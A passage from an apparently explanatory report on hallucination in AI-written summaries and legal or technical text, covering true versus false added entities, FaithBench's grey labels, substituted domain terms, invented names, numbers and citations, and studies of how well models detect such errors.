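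Cao, Dong and Cheung (2022), in *Hallucinated but Factual! Inspecting the Factuality of Hallucinations in Abstractive Summarization*, found a much higher share of true additions. They argue for tolerating such additions, using the example of an article that mentions only "Mr Juncker". The summary calls him "European Commission President Jean-Claude Juncker", which is correct and helps readers who don't know him. To see how common such cases were, they labelled the 2,838 entities (names, places, dates and numbers) in 800 summaries of BBC articles generated by BART, a later summariser.

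| Type of entity | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Supported by the article | 1,921 | 67.7% |
| Added and true | 441 | 15.5% |
| Added and false | 421 | 14.8% |
| Intrinsic error | 55 | 1.9% |

About half of the added entities were true. BART may have been better than BERTS2S, but the two studies also counted different things. Maynez and colleagues judged whole summaries, so one false detail was enough to make a summary false. One summary gave the correct year, 2016, but still counted as false because it called the candidate "Zac Goldwin". All three annotators also had to agree before a summary counted as true. Cao and colleagues judged each entity separately, but they counted an addition as false if there was no evidence online for or against it.

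They also tried to separate true additions from false ones automatically. Their method hides an entity *e* and has language models estimate its probability twice, first from *c*, the rest of the summary, and then from *c* together with the source *S*:

- prior probability: P(*e* | *c*)
- posterior probability: P(*e* | *c*, *S*)

False additions tended to have low prior and posterior probabilities, while true additions usually had a high posterior probability. For example, an article about a Mr Juncker addressing the European Parliament makes "Jean-Claude" a likely first name, even if the article never gives it. A classifier then compared each entity with the labelled entities that had the most similar probabilities, and also used whether the entity appeared in the source.

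The classifier judged truth correctly for 91.0% of entities, compared with 81.3% for a rule that treated every entity missing from the source as false. Its accuracy was 78.5% on the 2020 summaries, which were noisier and whose labels Cao and colleagues had to convert. The classifier and the rule both scored 92.9% at finding additions, whether true or false. The method measures how well a name fits, so it would probably be less reliable for errors that fit well, such as a wrong section of the right statute. It also checks only entities, so it can miss a wrong diagnosis or legal conclusion in which every name is correct.

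Language models also struggled to make this distinction. Qi, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs’ Assessment of Mixed-Context Hallucination Through the Lens of Summarization*, built 1,336 test summaries, about a third of them with a true addition and a third with a false one. The additions were descriptions inserted after names. Belfast, for example, was followed by "a city of the United Kingdom" in one version and "a city in America" in another. GPT-4o, a model from 2024, did best at sorting the summaries into three groups, but scored only 0.50, where random guessing scored 0.32 and perfect sorting would score 1.

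Qi and colleagues then examined 30 of GPT-4o's mistakes. In 19 of them, the model had found no hallucination, either because it relied on background knowledge or because it treated the added words as if they came from the article. A model used as a judge may therefore accept a true addition, such as where Belfast is, even when its instructions say to count anything the article doesn't support as an error. However, the inserted phrases are artificial, and newer judges may do better.

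### FaithBench and its grey labels

*FaithBench*, first released in October 2024, was an attempt to record true and disputed additions separately. Its first version contained 660 summaries, made by ten language models from 66 passages. Bao and colleagues chose summaries that automatic detectors disagreed about, reasoning that people's time was better spent on hard cases than obvious ones. The version published in 2025 has 750 summaries of 75 passages, and its figures differ slightly from those in the first version.

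Bao and colleagues looked for hard cases by running five detectors, including GPT-4o as a judge, on summaries from a public hallucination leaderboard. They kept passages for which the detectors disagreed about at least seven of the ten summaries. Some passages were designed to cause mistakes, for instance by combining facts about two unrelated people in the same profession. The detectors did poorly on the selected summaries, and most scored close to chance.

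Eleven annotators, most of them experts in hallucination detection, marked suspicious spans and gave each one a label:

- *Questionable* spans are not clearly hallucinations, and people may reasonably disagree about them.
- *Benign* spans are clearly hallucinations, but world knowledge, common sense or logic supports them and a reader would accept or welcome them.
- *Unwanted* spans are clear hallucinations that are not benign. They either contradict the passage or add something that is neither inferable from it nor true.

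A summary with no marked spans was labelled *consistent*. Any other summary took the label of its worst span, on a scale from benign to questionable to unwanted. This scale mixes how harmful a hallucination is ("benign") with how sure the annotator is that the span is a hallucination ("questionable").

Annotators agreed less when the grey labels were included. Bao and colleagues measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance-level agreement. Alpha was 0.748 for consistent and unwanted summaries alone, 0.679 with benign as a third category, and 0.58 with questionable as the third category and benign merged with consistent. These values were calculated after the annotators had discussed their disagreements. Before that, alpha was sometimes as low as 0.

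The labels allow three error rates for the same summaries. In the first version, Claude 3.5 Sonnet had an unwanted hallucination in 49.18% of its summaries, which put it fourth out of ten models. Counting questionable cases raised its rate to 62.3% and moved it to fifth place. Counting benign cases as well raised it to 83.61%, in seventh place. The published version gives similar results, with each model's rank in brackets:

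| Model | Unwanted only | Unwanted and questionable | All three labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 40.0% (1) | 53.3% (1) | 66.7% (2) |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 44.0% (2) | 53.3% (1) | 61.3% (1) |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 48.0% (3) | 54.7% (3) | 68.0% (3) |
| Claude-3.5-Sonnet | 48.0% (3) | 61.3% (4) | 82.7% (7) |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 53.3% (5) | 66.7% (6) | 77.3% (5) |
| Gemini-1.5-Flash | 56.0% (6) | 64.0% (5) | 69.3% (4) |
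| Phi-3-mini | 65.3% (7) | 74.7% (7) | 80.0% (6) |
| Command-R | 68.0% (8) | 84.0% (10) | 92.0% (10) |
| Mistral-7B | 69.3% (9) | 77.3% (8) | 84.0% (8) |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 73.3% (10) | 78.7% (9) | 85.3% (9) |

Under the tolerant rule in the first column, Claude and Llama-3.1-70B tie with 36 unwanted summaries each out of 75. Under the strict rule in the last column, Claude has 62 and Llama 51. A hallucination rate therefore means little without the rule used to count errors. The rates are high because the benchmark contains only hard cases, and models close in rank can differ by only one or two summaries.

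The strict column is arguably the right one for this test, because the prompt instructed the models to "stick to the answers provided solely by the text in the passage". A model that added background knowledge did not follow that instruction, even if the addition was true.

### Where the grey labels went wrong

Ding and colleagues found the definitions of "benign" and "questionable" too vague to apply consistently. One *FaithBench* passage mentions the 46th year of the Booker Prize, and a summary calls it the 2014 prize. Every annotator marked the sentence as consistent, although the added year is much like the "2016" added to the Goldsmith article. Another passage, from a golf article, reports that five holes-in-one in a day equalled a record. The summary falsely credits the record to one player's two holes-in-one, but two of the four annotators called the sentence questionable and one called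 it benign.

A later study that used documents from *FaithBench* puts sentences that need outside knowledge in a separate class. Annotators have to cite a reliable web page as proof of an addition, rather than judge whether a reader would welcome it. The study relabelled the existing *FaithBench* summaries and added new ones by later models. Only 3% of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's sentences were unfaithful, the lowest share of any model, whereas it had ranked seventh of ten under *FaithBench*'s rule. The two sets of rates aren't directly comparable, since the later study counts sentences instead of whole summaries and leaves out some of the passages.

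In GPT-5's output, 6% of sentences were unfaithful, and Ding and colleagues classed another 16% as "not sure". Most of the "not sure" sentences need outside knowledge, so the error rate is 6% if such sentences are accepted and could be as high as 22% if they count as errors.

*RAGTruth* (2024) counts information missing from the source as hallucination even if it may be true, but tags such spans as "implicit_true". Users of the dataset can therefore choose whether to count these spans as errors. Someone checking summaries of court judgments can include them, and someone producing news digests can leave them out.

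## Substituted domain terms

"Automobile" and "vehicle" are often interchangeable in everyday speech, but Quebec law distinguishes them. A vehicle moves by mechanical or human force, while an automobile moves only by mechanical force (Beauchemin, Albert-Rochette et al., *JUDGEBERT*, 2025). A bicycle is therefore a vehicle but not an automobile. If an insurance contract covers "your automobile" and a summary changes this to "your vehicle", a policyholder might expect a payment for a wrecked bicycle.

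A *substituted domain term* is a word in the summary that would pass as a paraphrase in ordinary language but names something different in the field. Flagging words that don't appear in the source is little help in finding these errors, because any reworded text contains many such words and most are harmless.

### A test for substitutions

A checker can test a suspicious replacement in four steps:

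1. Find the definition of the original term. Contracts and standards often define their own terms, so the source is the first place to look, followed by a statute or reference work for the field.
2. Find the definition of the replacement in the same place.
3. Look for a case that falls under one definition and not the other.
4. Apply both sentences to that case. If the source's sentence could be true while the new one is false, the source does not support the new one.

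If no case separates the two words, they are synonyms. "Emesis" and "vomiting" pass the test this way.

In a constructed example, a lease defines "assign" as transferring the whole remaining term to someone else, and "sublet" as renting out the flat for part of the term while remaining the tenant. Clause 9 reads, "The tenant may not assign this lease." A summary reads, "The tenant may not sublet the flat." The summary forbids a tenant who goes abroad for three months from renting the flat to a friend, but clause 9 does not. A tenant who is leaving for good could wrongly assign the lease, because the summary mentions only subletting. Many readers would miss the difference because both sentences seem to forbid letting somebody else move in.

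The engineering example is also constructed. An inspection report reads, "The review found 14 faults in the pump controller's software", and a summary changes "faults in" to "failures of". In software engineering, a fault is a defect in the program, and a failure is an occasion when the running system doesn't do what it should. A mistake in an emergency routine that has never run is a fault, but it hasn't caused a failure. A manager who read the summary might take the pump out of service, thinking the controller had broken down 14 times.

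The fourth step matters because some term substitutions don't introduce an error. A broader term is usually safe in a report of a single event, but often not in a rule. For example, "an automobile hit the wall" supports "a vehicle hit the wall", since every automobile is a vehicle, but "the policy covers every automobile" doesn't support "the policy covers every vehicle".

A substituted term can be an intrinsic or extrinsic error. "Sublet" is an intrinsic error because the word appears in the lease, while "failures" is extrinsic if it doesn't appear in the inspection report.

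### Four forms

The most detailed labels for substituted terms come from translation. *TERMJUDGE* (2026) presents an automatic check of translated terminology, with labels that specialists developed for marking errors in machine translations. The labels don't transfer perfectly to rewriting within one language, because a translator has to find a new word for almost every term, while a rewriter can keep the original. They still suggest a useful division of these errors into four forms.

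| Form | Translation from English to French | Constructed example in English |
|---|---|---|
| A neighbouring term, which is the correct name of a different concept | "Tremor" became *tremblement de terre*, "earthquake" | "Assign" becomes "sublet" |
| A general word or phrase | "Lithospheric mantle" became a phrase meaning "deep layer under the Earth's crust" | "Negligence" becomes "carelessness" |
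| An invented term | "Word embedding" (a word's representation as numbers) became *incorporation de mots*, which specialists don't use | "Limitation period" becomes "claim expiry window" |
| A mishandled acronym | "MORB", a type of basalt, became "BDRM", although French geologists keep "MORB" | "MTBF" (mean time between failures) becomes "maximum time before failure" |

The test differs slightly for each form. If a general word has no technical definition, the checker uses its ordinary meaning. For example, a driver who looks at a phone and hits nobody is careless, but the law of negligence generally requires harm. An invented term has no definition at all. Readers may guess what "claim expiry window" means, but no statute defines it. For acronyms, the checker compares the expansions. MTBF stands for "mean time between failures", so an MTBF of 10,000 hours is an average, while "maximum time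 between failures" would imply that every pump will have failed by 10,000 hours.

To test whether the method judges terms as people do, the *TERMJUDGE* researchers compared its verdicts with human labels on ten machine-translated geoscience articles. The annotators had marked a wrong equivalent for 371 of the 3,373 occurrences of technical terms:

- 111 were neighbouring terms.
- 95 were compound terms with at least one wrong part.
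- 65 were invented terms.
- 43 were general words or paraphrases.
- 57 were terms left in English by mistake, or translated when they should have stayed as they were.

The scoring scale gives 1 penalty point for a neighbouring term and 3 for an invented one. The reverse order seems more sensible for summaries and other rewritten documents, because an invented term may look odd to readers, while a neighbouring term such as "sublet" looks normal and gives them a false belief about a real legal act.

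The method is also meant to separate errors from legitimate variation. Each term has an expected translation, taken from a glossary if possible, and a language model, GPT-4.1 mini, judges whether any other translation is acceptable. In one document, the glossary gave *thérapeutique* for "treatment", but the translation used *traitement* throughout. The model correctly accepted this, whereas a simple comparison with the glossary would have counted an error each time the term appeared.

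The model was much less reliable with invented terms, accepting 40 of the 65 that the annotators had marked. For example, it wrongly described a literal translation of "rate and state friction" as an established French term. Overall, the method found about 61% of the errors, and about 63% of the errors it reported were real.

When researchers put a glossary of preferred terms into the translation prompts of four open models, wrong equivalents fell from 11.7% to 8.4% of terms in written research papers and from 18.6% to 9.3% in transcribed talks. These rates are rough because the method that produced them is imperfect. A system that summarises contracts could use the definitions clause as a glossary.

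### What experts noticed in answers about their own papers

A real example of a wrongly expanded acronym comes from NASA's Langley Research Center. In *An Expert Schema for Evaluating Large Language Model Errors*, Martin-Boyle, Humphreys and colleagues (2026) tested a system that answers questions about scientific papers by searching them for relevant sentences. The system gives these sentences to Mixtral-8x7B, an older open model, with instructions to use only that material.

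Two scientists on the research team wrote 68 questions about nine of their own papers and commented on the answers. One question concerned "BVI noise", the sound a helicopter makes when a rotor blade meets the swirling air left by another blade. BVI stands for "Blade Vortex Interaction", but the system expanded it as "Boundary Value Problem", a mathematical term that doesn't match the letters. It then based its explanation on the wrong term and discussed monopole terms, although BVI noise relates to dipole terms, which describe a different type of sound source. The explanation would have seemed coherent to a reader who didn't know the acronym.

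The 68 answers contained many other errors. One cited page 13 of a ten-page article, and another cited table 19 of a paper with four tables. Some references had wrong journal names, authors or identifiers. One answer gave differences of under 2% and up to 16% between test results, but the paper's range was 1% to 14%. Another used the symbol *p<sub>x</sub>* for the paper's *p<sub>a</sub>(x, t)*, and a third described a theme of "all three papers" when there were four papers. The team sorted the errors into 20 patterns, which also covered omissions and poor formatting.

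Knowing the subject affected which errors a reader noticed. When an answer about testing a microphone array omitted the main early test, the scientist noticed that the omission distorted the order of events, while the system's developer recorded only that details were missing.

The team then recruited ten more scientists and engineers, with 10 to 45 years of research experience. Each chose three papers they had written and asked twelve questions about them. In a two-hour session, they commented freely on the answers and then went through a checklist of 34 questions based on the error patterns.

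| Type of hallucination | Experts who noticed it unprompted | Experts who found it with the checklist |
|---|---|---|
| Any type | 6 | 4 |
| Invented or wrongly defined term | 1 | 0 |
| Invented number | 1 | 0 |
| Invented page, section, table or figure number | 1 | 2 |
| Invented citation details | 1 | 8 |
| Invented equation | 2 | Not on the checklist |
| False technical content | 3 | Not on the checklist |
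| False general knowledge or related literature | 3 | Not on the checklist |

The last column seems to count only new findings. For example, all ten experts noticed unprompted that the system had misread a paper, but the checklist count for that error is zero.

The checklist helped most with citations. Before using it, only one expert had set out to check them, and another noticed a mistake because it was in the expert's own name. With the checklist, eight experts found invented citation details, although the study's text names only five of them. Some of this improvement may come from rereading the answers, since the checklist always came last.

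The checklist didn't help with terminology. The answers may have contained few wrong terms, or a reminder to look for them may not help much because the reader still has to recognise each one. Martin-Boyle and colleagues did not establish how many errors the answers contained, so the counts can't distinguish between these explanations.

The categories also overlap. One expert asked what a diffractive optic is, and the system answered that it changes light through "reflection, refraction, absorption, and diffusion". The expert objected that the optic works by diffraction. The study classified this error as false technical content, but it may be a substituted term, with "diffusion" replacing "diffraction". Another expert asked how a crash-safety system helps during "nominal operation", which means normal running, and the answer treated a crash as nominal.

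These experts knew the papers better than almost anyone, so other readers would probably miss more errors. A newer model would probably make fewer, and the researchers caution that their findings may not fully apply to more powerful systems. They also found that the long checklist tired the experts.

### How well models know technical terms

A model can avoid some substitutions by keeping the source's terms, but to replace them safely it has to know what they mean. *Large Language Models Have Unreliable Understanding of Software Engineering Terminology* (Ejaz, Peña and Herbold, 2026) tested this with definitions from an international standard. Its examples of terms that engineers must not interchange include the pairs "fault"/"failure" and "verification"/"validation".

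They took 4,618 definitions and made a false version of each by removing a qualifying phrase or replacing key words. In the definition of an ontology, for instance, "terms" became "relation" and "knowledge" became "aspects". They then asked five models whether each definition was correct, testing GPT-5.2 with and without step-by-step reasoning.

| Model | Correct definitions accepted | Replaced words rejected | Missing phrases rejected |
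|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 74.6% | 83.2% | 48.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 37.8% | 98.3% | 91.6% |
| GPT-5.2 with reasoning | 33.2% | 99.0% | 93.9% |
| GPT-5 Nano | 32.9% | 96.0% | 87.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 22.2% | 95.5% | 89.6% |
| GPT-5.2 without reasoning | 16.3% | 98.7% | 94.4% |

Most of the models also rejected most of the correct definitions, so their high rejection rates are weaker evidence that they can detect false ones. Opus 4.6 was the exception. It accepted most definitions, including many false ones, sometimes after identifying the problem. The prompt may have made the task harder than intended because, as printed, it has a place for the definition but not for the term being defined.

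All the models detected replaced words more often than missing phrases. However, software had chosen the replacements from words with loosely similar meanings, so many were cruder than "failure" for "fault". The results therefore don't show that models would detect a replacement closer in meaning to the original term.

The missing phrases reveal a different weakness, in which a model fills the gap from background knowledge. The standard defines standby redundancy as the use of spare elements that stay inactive "until a failure occurs in a primary element". GPT-5.2 with reasoning accepted a version without the last four words, but its explanation still mentioned the primary element. A model that checks a summary could overlook a dropped qualifier in the same way.

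A model's stated confidence is a poor guide to whether a term is right. In *On the Use of LLMs for Specialised Terminology*, Minder, Wisniewski and Kübler (2026) asked four models for the French equivalents of 160 terms from Earth science and language technology. One model translated "volatile cycling", the circulation of substances such as water through the Earth, with the French word for recycling. The models' stated confidence was somewhat lower for wrong answers, but often still high.

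The researchers then asked Claude Sonnet 4.5, the best performer, to support each term with a scientific source and a sentence from it, and told it not to invent anything. Most of the sources did not exist in the form given, and the researchers could not find any of the sentences. Asking a model to justify its choice of term therefore does not replace looking up the definition.

Models are prone to a similar error with the names of statutes. *Fine-tuning Large Language Models for Improving Factuality in Legal Question Answering* (Hu, Gan and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model that calls the "Clean Air Act" the "Air Protection Act". The new name sounds like a paraphrase, but a statute's title identifies one particular law, so the altered title may refer to a different law or to none.

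Hu and colleagues tested models on 1,988 legal questions and counted a cited statute as correct only if its name, number and content were all accurate. By this measure, 16.0% of the statutes GPT-4o cited were correct, and 5.0% of those Llama 3.1 405B cited. These models answered from memory, whereas a model summarising a judgment can copy the title, so its error rate should be much lower. It can still introduce an error when the judgment mentions only "the Act" and the model supplies a full title.

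### Legal meaning in simplified insurance clauses

Beauchemin and colleagues studied 297 passages from Quebec insurance forms that GPT-4 Turbo had rewritten in simpler French. Five law students rated how well each version preserved the legal meaning, from 1 to 10. They first chose a broad range, such as "accurate" or "seems imprecise", then subtracted a point for each error.

The students disagreed a lot, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.10, barely above chance. Three of them often gave full marks, while the other two more often gave the lowest score. The substitution test begins with a definition elsewhere in the form, which the students couldn't consult because they saw each passage without the rest of the form.

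The instructions counted switching back and forth between "automobile" and "vehicle" as a consistency error, but not replacing "automobile" with "vehicle" throughout. A student who thought the full replacement altered the coverage had to penalise it under another heading.

General similarity measures matched the students' ratings poorly. Of the seven that the researchers tested, four scored the simplified text higher than the students did in 77% to 82% of cases, and the other three did so in 28% to 30%. Such measures tend to reward related words, and a substituted term is usually closely related to the original.

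The researchers also trained their own measure, JUDGEBERT, on the students' average ratings. On passages held back from training, its scores correlated with those averages at 0.74, compared with 0.46 for the best general measure, BERTScore. When the researchers added pairs of identical sentences and pairs of unrelated ones, JUDGEBERT's correlation rose to 0.97 and BERTScore's rose to 0.94, so these easy pairs explain much of the improvement. The 0.74 is more informative, though the students whose ratings were averaged often disagreed with each other.

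### When the term has to go

A plain-language version of a contract is supposed to replace terms its readers don't know, so a checker can't treat every missing term as an error. The safest replacement is the term's definition. For example, "You may not hand over the rest of your lease to someone else" keeps the meaning of clause 9 without the word "assign". A writer can also keep the term and explain it, which helps readers who later have to discuss the lease with a lawyer.

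Replacing a domain term with a single plain word is riskier. Under the Quebec definition, "automobile" includes motorcycles, so replacing it with "car" narrows the meaning. The difference doesn't matter if the policy covers one named car. If it covers every automobile the customer owns, "car" wrongly excludes motorcycles, while "vehicle" wrongly includes bicycles.

The harm also depends on the clause. In a clause that grants coverage, "vehicle" makes the coverage sound broader than it is. In an exclusion, it could persuade a cyclist not to make a valid claim. A policyholder who reads "vehicle" as "car" may never notice the problem, but in a dispute the insurer will rely on the contract's definition. A plain-language version therefore has to be accurate in both the everyday sense its readers will use and the legal sense used to decide their claims.

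### A synonym inside quotation marks

Some replacements pass the test but are still wrong because they misquote the source. The Harlow judgment refers to a claim filed "eleven days after the two-year limit expired". Suppose a summary quotes the judge as writing that Harlow filed "eleven days after the two-year deadline expired". "Limit" and "deadline" apply to the same cases here, so the sentence would be a fair paraphrase without the quotation marks, but the quotation is false because the judge didn't write "deadline".

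An altered quotation is a hallucination about the judge's wording, not a substituted domain term. A lawyer who copies it into a brief will misquote the court, which is one reason legal test sets include such errors. Altered quotations are easier to catch than most errors in this section because a checker can search the source for the exact words.

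## Invented specifics: names, numbers, dates and citations

One summary of an Indian Supreme Court judgment reports that a magistrate convicted a man "under Section 387 of the Indian Penal Code". The judgment doesn't mention section 387. Deroy, Ghosh and Ghosh (2024), in *Applicability of Large Language Models and Generative Models for Legal Case Judgement*, found the error by comparing the two texts. A reader of the summary alone would have no reason to suspect it, because a conviction has to be under some section and the Code has 511 of them.

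An *invented specific* is a name, number, date, citation or similar detail that the source does not give for the matter being described. These errors are often harder to spot than substituted terms. A lawyer may notice "sublet" where "assign" belongs because the words mean different things, but a wrong section number can look as plausible as the right one.

An annotator looks for the detail in the source and, if it is there, checks whether it belongs to the same person, event or object. Details that follow from the source by simple arithmetic, such as George Harrison's age, also count as supported.

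### Three origins

An invented name, number, date or citation can be absent from the source, moved from elsewhere in the source, or blended from two of its details. Suppose a data sheet reads, "Valve KV-210 opens at 6 bar. Valve KT-350 opens at 9 bar." A summary could say that KV-210 opens at 12 bar, that it opens at 9 bar, or that the sheet lists a valve KV-350.

| Origin | Generated text | Type of error |
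|---|---|---|
| Absent | "Valve KV-210 opens at 7 bar." | Extrinsic |
| Moved | "Valve KV-210 opens at 9 bar." | Intrinsic |
| Blended | "Valve KV-350 opens at 9 bar." | Intrinsic |

A search for "7 bar" finds nothing, which exposes the first error. A search for "9 bar" succeeds, so the checker also has to read which valve the number describes. The blended name "KV-350" is easy to misclassify as an absent detail because a search for it also finds nothing. The checker has to look for its parts separately to see that both came from the data sheet. *From Tokens to Semantics* (2026), a study that includes summaries of financial text, uses similar labels to distinguish fabricated details, facts attached to the wrong entity and merged claims.

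A detail that is missing from the source doesn't necessarily contradict anything in it. *When Citations Mislead?* (2026) tests whether models can check claims about court decisions. Some of the false claims in the test include the length of a criminal sentence, a filing date or a trial judge's name that fits the case but isn't in the decision.

An error can have more than one origin. In another Indian case, a summary named "the Honorable M.L. Mehta" as the judge. According to Deroy and colleagues, the judgment mentions an advocate called K. L. Mehta but no judge of that name. The summary gave the advocate's surname to the judge and changed one initial.

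A model can also take details from a different document. For *ChatGPT Unveils Its Limits* (2025), researchers gave ChatGPT judgments one at a time and asked for the principles of law in each. For one judgment, it returned three invented principles on unrelated topics. The study also describes mix-ups with judgments that ChatGPT had analysed earlier. A detail carried over this way is extrinsic because the judgment being analysed doesn't contain it, even though another does.

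### An amount and a statute from one UK case

Deroy and colleagues summarised 100 judgments from the UK Supreme Court and 100 from India's. They used general models such as GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 Turbo, and older summarisers trained on legal text, all of which are now out of date. They found errors in almost every summary they checked by hand, but they concentrated on sentences that automatic measures had marked as suspicious, and they give no overall error rate.

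Two of their examples come from summaries of the UK Supreme Court's *Szepietowski (nee Seery) v The National Crime Agency* (2013). The Serious Organised Crime Agency wanted to recover money from Mrs Szepietowski by making a claim against her home. Davinci, an OpenAI model from 2022, described this as an "attempt to recover £4.5m from her". The judgment contains no such amount, but it does contain several numbers that could have led to it:

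- Some US $2.5m, allegedly from drug trafficking, reached her husband's law firm in 1999.
- Clause 4.5 of a later settlement set out what would happen if the authorities wanted to sell two particular properties early.
- The authorities had expected to recover just over £5.4m by selling the properties that the couple handed over.
- The sum in dispute was just over £1.24m.

Deroy and colleagues suggest that the model produced £4.5m by confusing $2.5m with clause 4.5, though they state this as fact in one place and only as a possibility in another. If they are right, the amount is a blend, with its digits taken from a clause number. But the model could also have swapped the digits of £5.4m, or produced the amount without using either number. A long judgment contains so many numbers that a match with one of them is weak evidence of blending. Extrinsic is the safer label, because £4.5m isn't in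 the source. Changing it to $2.5m wouldn't have corrected the summary either, since the agency was trying to recover about £1.24m.

In the other summary, Lord Neuberger had agreed to a judgment barring him from future violations of "Section 17(a) of the Securities Act of 1933", an American provision against fraud in the sale of securities. The statute is an extrinsic error because it does not appear in the UK judgment. The summary came from LegLED, a summariser trained on American legal documents, which probably explains the mistake. The UK judgment does contain the word "securities", but for property pledged against a debt, so a checker has to search for the full name of the Act.

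The same sentence contains an intrinsic error. Lord Neuberger was the court's President and wrote the judgment printed under his name, but the summary presents him as a defendant.

Deroy and colleagues also tried to repair such errors automatically. Their method finds every name and number in a summary that isn't in the judgment, then replaces it with the most similar one from the judgment. In one summary, it correctly changed "Rs. 26,500" to "Rs. 29,500". In another, it restored a judge's name but left the ruling dated 1 February 2020, decades after the court decided the case.

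This kind of repair can also hide errors. If the most similar detail is the wrong one, a detail missing from the source is replaced by one that belongs elsewhere in it, and a later search of the source will find the replacement and seem to confirm it. For "£4.5m", the possible replacements include $2.5m, £5.4m and £1.24m, and of these only £1.24m would be right.

### Four errors in a legal citation

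A legal citation contains several specifics, and any of them can be wrong while the others are right. For example, *Aves v. Shah*, 997 F.2d 762, 767 (10th Cir. 1993) begins with the parties' names. The case starts on page 762 of volume 997 of a series of printed court reports abbreviated "F.2d", and the passage the writer relies on is on page 767. The brackets give the court and the year.

Two studies from 2026 classify such errors. Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026), in *Who Checks the Citations?*, based their categories on mistakes in real American court filings. Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *LexAgentHallu*, studied AI agents that answer questions about Chinese law, and their examples mostly concern statutes. Both studies also cover real authorities cited for something they don't support, which is a kind of misattributed claim. The other citation errors fall into four groups:

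| Error | Example | How to check it |
|---|---|---|
| Invented authority | "Graham v. Nyquist (1974)", which is not a real case. "Article 1300 of the Civil Code", although China's code has 1,260 articles. | Search for the authority, in more than one database if necessary. |
| Real authority, wrong details | "Tinch v. Video Indus. Servs., Inc.", with a database number that belongs to *Dolberry v. Jakob*. | Look up the number and compare the names. |
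| Wrong page or paragraph | Page 511 instead of 514. Paragraph 2 of Article 142 instead of paragraph 1. | Read the passage in a copy with the official page or paragraph numbers. |
| Altered quotation | A dispute that "resides within those exclusions", where the court wrote "falls within those carve-outs". | Search the full text for the exact words. |

Altered quotations are the easiest of these to check for anyone who has the full text. Wrong details are also easy to check if the checker compares every part of the citation with the same record. Confirming that an authority is invented takes longer, because a failed search may only mean that the database is incomplete. "Article 1300" is an exception, because the length of the code shows that no such article exists. Page numbers are often the hardest to check, because many free copies of American judgments lack them.

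When a text is supposed to report a source, citing a real authority is still an error if the source doesn't cite it. One type of false claim in *When Citations Mislead?* adds a legally relevant precedent that the decision never cites. Someone checking the claim could confirm in a legal database that the precedent is real, but would find the error only by checking the decision. Part of the work is also easier, because someone checking a summary can search one document for each citation instead of all published law.

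Similar errors occur in the reference lists of technical papers. *Testing Our Foundations* (2026) identified 30 hallucinated references in 14 papers on computing education. One reference gave the title and venue of a real paper, but every author was wrong. At one conference, the number of hallucinated references rose from 3 in the 2025 proceedings to 17 in 2026.

*Compound Deception in Elite Peer Review* (2026) examined 100 fabricated citations in papers from NeurIPS 2025, a leading AI conference, and classed 66 as total fabrications. Another citation gave the identification number of a real preprint, but with a different title and different authors. A reviewer who only checked that the number worked would have missed the mistake. Readers can spot other errors without a search, such as the reference in the NASA Langley study to page 13 of a ten-page article.

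### How well AI systems find citation errors

Liu and colleagues built a test from 1,000 excerpts of American appeal briefs filed between 2012 and 2021, before language models were in common use. They planted errors in half of the excerpts and added 300 statements that language models had written about what particular cases decided. The AI systems being tested had to mark every wrong passage, and could search the web and look up cases in CourtListener, a free database of court opinions.

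The table shows the share of planted errors that three of the systems found. Claude Opus 4.8 ran in Claude Code, Anthropic's agent software, and the other two ran in software that the researchers adapted.

| Planted error | GPT-5 | Claude Opus 4.8 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-existent citation | 100% | 93.5% | 100% |
| Wrong case name or number | 100% | 83.8% | 100% |
| Wrong page | 52.8% | 3.6% | 18.9% |
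| Altered quotation | 95.2% | 71.7% | 78.6% |

GPT-5 found 84.4% of all errors, including misrepresented cases, but only 40.8% of the passages it marked contained errors. Opus 4.8 found only 62.8% of the errors, but 76.1% of its marks were correct. Which system is more useful depends on who handles the warnings. A law clerk with time to check each one may prefer GPT-5, while a busy lawyer might start ignoring a tool whose warnings are mostly wrong. Without the search tools, GPT-5 found only 58.2% of the errors.

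The systems did poorly on page numbers partly because they couldn't always access them. Official page numbers often come from commercial publishers, and about a fifth of the opinions the systems retrieved had no page numbers or no usable text. A stronger model can't get a missing page number from the opinion itself, but it may find the number quoted elsewhere, as GPT-5 sometimes did. *Is this Citation on Point?* (2026) describes a similar weakness, with models accepting citations to the right case but the wrong page.

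Gaps in the database also led to false alarms. The test included 132 correct citations that a CourtListener lookup could not find. Gemini 2.5 Flash flagged 65.9% of them as errors, GPT-5 flagged 25.0% and Opus 4.8 about 11%. The more careful systems looked for evidence elsewhere or left the question open.

The perfect scores for non-existent citations probably overstate performance. These citations combined random numbers with names of court reports that don't exist, such as "Cal. Rptr. 4th". A model that invents a case is likely to use the name of a real series, which makes the citation look more plausible. The test was also small, with only about 31 non-existent citations and 53 wrong page numbers, based on the published percentages.

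During the test, GPT-5 flagged more than ten mistakes that people had made in the original briefs. One brief cited volume 587 of the Supreme Court's reports instead of volume 567. A wrong number therefore does not prove that a machine wrote the text.

Zhou and colleagues instead tested error detection by having a language model judge each agent's work using a checklist based on a verified answer. The model's decisions matched those of legal experts 86.9% of the time, while the experts agreed with each other 95.1% of the time. Judging with such a checklist is easier than checking a citation without an answer key. The agreement rate also covers many kinds of legal error, so it doesn't show how well the model recognises invented authorities.

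### Rates that do not belong together

Few of these studies measure how often a model invents specifics when it rewrites a source. Some test answers from memory, and others test whether a system can find errors that researchers planted. Liu and colleagues tested detection and also asked eight ChatGPT models to draft legal documents from 92 prompts, which gave the facts of a case but left the models to supply the precedents from memory.

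The clearest test of memory comes from the Japanese bar exam. For *Expert Evaluation of LLM's Open-Ended Legal Reasoning on the Japanese Bar Exam*, Choi, Sakaguchi and Yamada (2026) collected 189 essay answers from three models, and a law graduate checked every statute and precedent the answers mentioned.

| Study | What the model had to work from | What the result measures |
|---|---|---|
| Deroy and colleagues | The judgment | Examples of errors in summaries, with no overall rate |
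| *ChatGPT Unveils Its Limits* | The judgment | Errors in extracted principles of law |
| *When Citations Mislead?* | The decision | Detection of planted errors |
| Liu and colleagues, drafting | Case facts, with citations from memory | About 25% of citations hallucinated for early models, 1.23% for the best and 6.57% for GPT-5.1 |
| Liu and colleagues, detection | Brief excerpts and search tools | Share of mostly planted errors found |
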